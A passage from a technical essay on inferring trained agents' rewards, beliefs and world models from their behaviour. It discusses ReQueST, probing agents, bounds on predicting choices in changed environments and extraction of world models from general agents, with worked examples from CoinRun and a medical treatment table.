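For trained agents, the analyst also knows the reward used in training and how well the agent learned to collect it, which nobody knows for people. An agent that reliably reaches coins on its training levels is very probably not trying to avoid them and failing, since training would have had to produce two faults that cancelled out exactly. This is strong evidence against the reversed pair, but it doesn't distinguish between goals that training rewarded equally, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end wall.

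Finally, a researcher can supply the mental states directly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. One who never goes to a café may dislike it or think it is shut. A neural network learns to tell these two explanations apart by comparing ten journeys that indicate the pedestrian's usual habits with five recent ones. If the pedestrian suddenly stops visiting a favourite place, that suggests a change of belief.

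The network learned from the simulator's record of every preference and belief. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the network can recover preferences and beliefs when trained with such labels, not that behaviour alone determines them. One could train a population of game-playing agents with known rewards and use those rewards as labels, but the results would apply to another agent only if it resembled that population.

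### Hypothetical behaviour and learned probing

Asking for judgements avoids having to infer a reward from someone's actions. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues did this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), with a method called ReQueST. They train a generative model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then search it for episodes to show a person, who rates what happens. The search maximises

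$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the generative model, and *J* measures how useful a rating would be. A large $\lambda$ keeps the episodes realistic, much like the penalty in the search for single frames.

There are four versions of *J*. One favours episodes on which several learned reward models disagree, another favours episodes unlike those already rated, and the other two favour very high and very low predicted reward. A person may rate an episode with high predicted reward as terrible, which corrects the reward model before any agent can exploit the error. Because a model of the environment generates the episodes, people can rate dangerous behaviour, such as driving off a road, without anyone carrying it out. In tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, the learned rewards transferred better to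 new starting conditions than those from earlier methods.

ReQueST infers what a person wants an agent to do, rather than what a trained agent values. Its assumption about planners is that people rate episodes correctly. A frozen agent can't rate episodes in the same way. The nearest equivalent is its value estimate, which its actions need not follow. But an analyst with several candidate rewards could adapt ReQueST's search to find an episode where they predict different actions, then run the agent there and see which reward predicted what it did.

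In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) train a second agent to find situations that reveal more about the agent being observed. In their simplest example, a demonstrator in the lower part of a room wants to reach the upper part, and the only way through is a gap at the left end of a wall. An observer who watches it take the same path every time may learn only the path. The probing agent can remove a block to make another gap, and the demonstrator then changes its route.

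The probing agent compresses what it has seen of the demonstrator's behaviour into a vector $m^t$, which it updates at every step and uses to predict the next action. It earns a reward for changing that vector:

$$r^t=\lVert m^t-m^{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The probing agent therefore learns to provoke behaviour that changes its model of the demonstrator. Shu and colleagues tested this on three grid-world tasks and a number-sorting task, training with a single layout or starting list each time. In new settings, the probing agent's model predicted the demonstrator's actions much more accurately than models trained by passive watching or random probing.

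They measured predictions of actions and did not try to identify a reward. Their demonstrators were also unusually cooperative. In the grid worlds, each demonstrator was a hand-written program that searched for the best plan in whatever layout it was given. They assumed it revealed its skills and intentions truthfully. If the probing agent blocked every route, the program waited until one opened.

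### Applying these results to a frozen network

A planning program works out a new route when someone moves a wall, but a trained network applies what it learned to whatever it now sees. Amin and Singh's proof requires an agent that acts optimally in every environment, including ones where its actions have new effects. The corridor example shows what happens when an agent doesn't meet this condition.

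Suppose the agent is a frozen network that always presses "right", and someone reverses the controls without giving it any way to notice. It now ends up in square 1 and stays there. An analyst who assumes that it is acting optimally gets the mirror image of the earlier conditions, $r_1\ge r_2$ and $r_1+r_2\ge 2r_3$. The only rewards that satisfy both these and the two conditions from the original corridor have $r_1=r_2=r_3$, so the analyst would conclude that the agent has no preference among the squares. But the agent may have wanted the right-hand end all along and not known that the controls had changed.

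When only constant rewards fit the behaviour of an agent with consistent habits, the most likely explanation is that it wasn't acting optimally in one of the environments. A less extreme failure to act optimally produces the wrong reward without this warning sign.

Allowing for occasional errors helps less when the errors share a cause. Suppose the agent takes the option it prefers 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, choosing the wall over the coin in five levels favours "prefers the wall" over "prefers the coin" by $4^5$, or about 1,000 to 1. But a frozen network that can't recognise a coin away from a wall will make the same mistake in all five levels. The five choices then provide little more evidence than one, and the odds are closer to 4 to 1.

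To retrain a copy of the agent in each new environment, the analyst would have to choose a reward. If the copy then collected coins, that might show only that the new training had rewarded coins.

As in the search for whole levels, it is safer to test only outcomes that the agent has the skill to reach, which here means leaving the controls unchanged. But Amin and Singh's guarantee depends on being able to build any environment. With a restricted set, some rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere remain indistinguishable. The analyst therefore has to choose between a restricted set of tests in which the agent is competent and a wider set that could settle the question if the agent were competent there too.

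### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Even if an agent's behaviour can't identify a single true reward, it might still help predict what the agent will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far past behaviour constrains the choices of an agent that acts on beliefs. It represents those beliefs as a causal model, and the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model.

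They make several generous assumptions. The agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The analyst can observe the utility *Y* as well as the decisions, and has enough data to know how often each outcome follows each decision in that environment. Someone then fixes a variable *Z* at the value *z*, and the agent knows about the change and reconsiders its decision.

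The quantity of interest is the agent's *preference gap*, the difference in expected utility between two decisions *d* and $d^*$ after the change. When *Y* is either 0 or 1, and the agent has no other information to go on, their bound comes to

$$\Delta_{d>d^*}\ \ge\ P_d(z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=0)-1$$

where $P_d(z,Y=1)$ is how often, under decision *d*, *Z* equals *z* without anyone fixing it and the outcome is good. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent can't choose $d^*$. The reasoning is that fixing *Z* at *z* makes no difference in cases where it would have had that value anyway, so the recorded outcomes still hold for them. In all the other cases, nobody knows what the agent believes would happen, and the bound assumes the worst for *d*.

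In one example, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. *Z* is blood pressure, and *Y* = 1 means a good outcome.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure *Z* | *Y* with treatment 0 | *Y* with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

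Treatment 1 works for three kinds of patient and treatment 0 for two, so the agent normally chooses treatment 1. Suppose everyone now takes a second drug that sets *Z* to 1. Patients with *Z* = 1 and a good outcome under treatment 1 make up 0.4 of the total, and those with *Z* = 1 and a bad outcome under treatment 0 make up 0.2. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least $0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$. By the same calculation, the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the analyst can't rule out either treatment.

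Bellot and colleagues describe two models the agent might have, both of which reproduce the table exactly. Under the first, fixing *Z* at 1 would make treatment 1 succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeed 20% of the time. Under the second, it would make treatment 1 succeed 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeed 80% of the time. Agents with these two models act identically until the second drug arrives and then choose opposite treatments.

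The bound can be informative when the new situation was already common. If 90% of patients already had *Z* = 1, and among them treatment 1 worked for 80% and treatment 0 for 30%, the bound would be $0.72+0.63-1=0.35$, and the agent would certainly avoid treatment 0. But neither of the two probabilities in the sum can exceed the share of cases in which *Z* already equals *z*. If the agent's decisions don't affect *Z*, the bound can therefore rule out a choice only when *z* occurs in more than half of the original cases. A coin away from the wall almost never occurs in ordinary CoinRun levels, so the bound would be close to −1 and uninformative.

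Weaker assumptions give weaker bounds:

| Change to the assumptions | Gap for treatment 1 is at least | Gap for treatment 0 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The agent's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases where *Y* is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The proxy may be unrelated to *Y* | −1 | −1 |

The last row applies to most analysts in this field, who don't know what utility the agent has learned to pursue. If the agent knows that something has changed but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour again gives no information about its choice. Evidence that the agent decides well in several environments tightens the bounds.

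Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that a person would have done equally well had they belonged to another group, a common definition of fairness. If a treatment works for 70% of one group, the agent could believe that being in the other group would have changed that success rate by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so nobody can conclude from behaviour that an agent believes its decisions are unfair.

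Behaviour does constrain beliefs about harm, defined as how often a patient would have done better with the alternative. The printed formula for harm seems to contain an error, because it gives a harm of 1 when both treatments always work, even though no one is harmed in that case. Under the definition above, the harm of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 lies between 0 and 0.4 in the example. In the table it is 0.2, since only the third kind of patient would have done better with treatment 0.

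These bounds describe an agent that learns of a change and recalculates, but a frozen game-playing network may do neither. If the changed environment produces images the network has already seen, it will act as before, and the analyst can predict its behaviour better than the theorem allows. If the images are new, the network may not maximise anything, and even the weak guarantee may fail. A language-model agent that reads about the change in its instructions is closer to the agent the theorem describes.

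### Recovering a world model from a policy

The same three researchers and David Abel also proved a result that seems to imply the opposite. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains an accurate model of its environment, and that an analyst can extract this model by watching how the agent responds to different goals. A world model here means the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

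The agent receives a goal as part of its input, and the goal can have several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. To measure one transition probability, the analyst gives the agent a goal that it can meet through either of two incompatible results. In both cases, the agent must return to state *s* and take action *a* a total of *n* times. The first result is that the outcome is *s′* at most *r* times, and the second is that it is *s′* more than *r* times. The agent must commit to one result, and its actions reveal which one it considers more likely.

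Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and *n* is 10. When *r* is 2, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, so a good agent bets on more than two. When *r* is 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so the agent switches to betting on at most three. A switch at *r* = 3 means the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With *n* = 100, the agent would switch at *r* = 30, which narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

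Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ is then at most

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.3, goals of 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07. With the same goal length and failure rate, the error for a probability of 0.01 is at most 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. So even a very capable agent might know nothing about rare events, which are often what safety tests are meant to find. Agents that pursue only immediate goals needn't have a world model, and no procedure could extract one from their policies.

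Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem, that general agents don't perform equally well at everything, by replacing the single guarantee with separate ones for individual transitions. An analyst could then trust the recovered model where the agent is demonstrably competent and disregard it elsewhere.

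The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of generalisation. Richens and colleagues vary the goal in a fixed environment, while Bellot and colleagues change how the environment works and keep the utility fixed. In the clinic example, an agent could pursue any number of goals and reveal every entry in the table of patients, including how often each outcome follows each treatment. But the two conflicting models agree on all those entries, so the recovered world model wouldn't show which treatment works better once a drug fixes everyone's blood pressure.

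Richens and colleagues make the same point with two variables that always change together. The transition probabilities can be identical whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*, and the direction of causation matters only when something outside the usual process changes one of the variables.

There are two ways to close the gap. If giving the second drug is one of the agent's own actions, its effects are part of the transition probabilities, and a general agent has to learn them. The agent must also be able to observe everything relevant to what happens next, which the theorem assumes but few real environments allow. If either condition fails, the agent has to perform well in environments where the mechanism has changed. Richens and Everitt showed in earlier work that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

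The extraction method can't be used on most agents in this field, because a network trained only to play CoinRun or Pong has no input for a goal. It might suit language models, which accept goals in words, but it would show only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent plans with it. The method also recovers the true environment, which is not necessarily what the agent believes, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the true environment. If the analyst instead assumes that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, the same procedure returns the agent's subjective model, including its mistakes.

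That version has to assume the agent's goal to infer its beliefs, and inverse reinforcement learning has to do the reverse. This is why the agent that followed the floor in the T-shaped maze could have had either an odd goal or a mistaken belief. Letting the episode continue after a wrong turn could help tell these apart. If the agent reached the empty end and then went back for the pill, it would be hard to argue that it had only wanted to follow the floor. If it stayed there, it might not want the pill, or it might never have learned to turn round.
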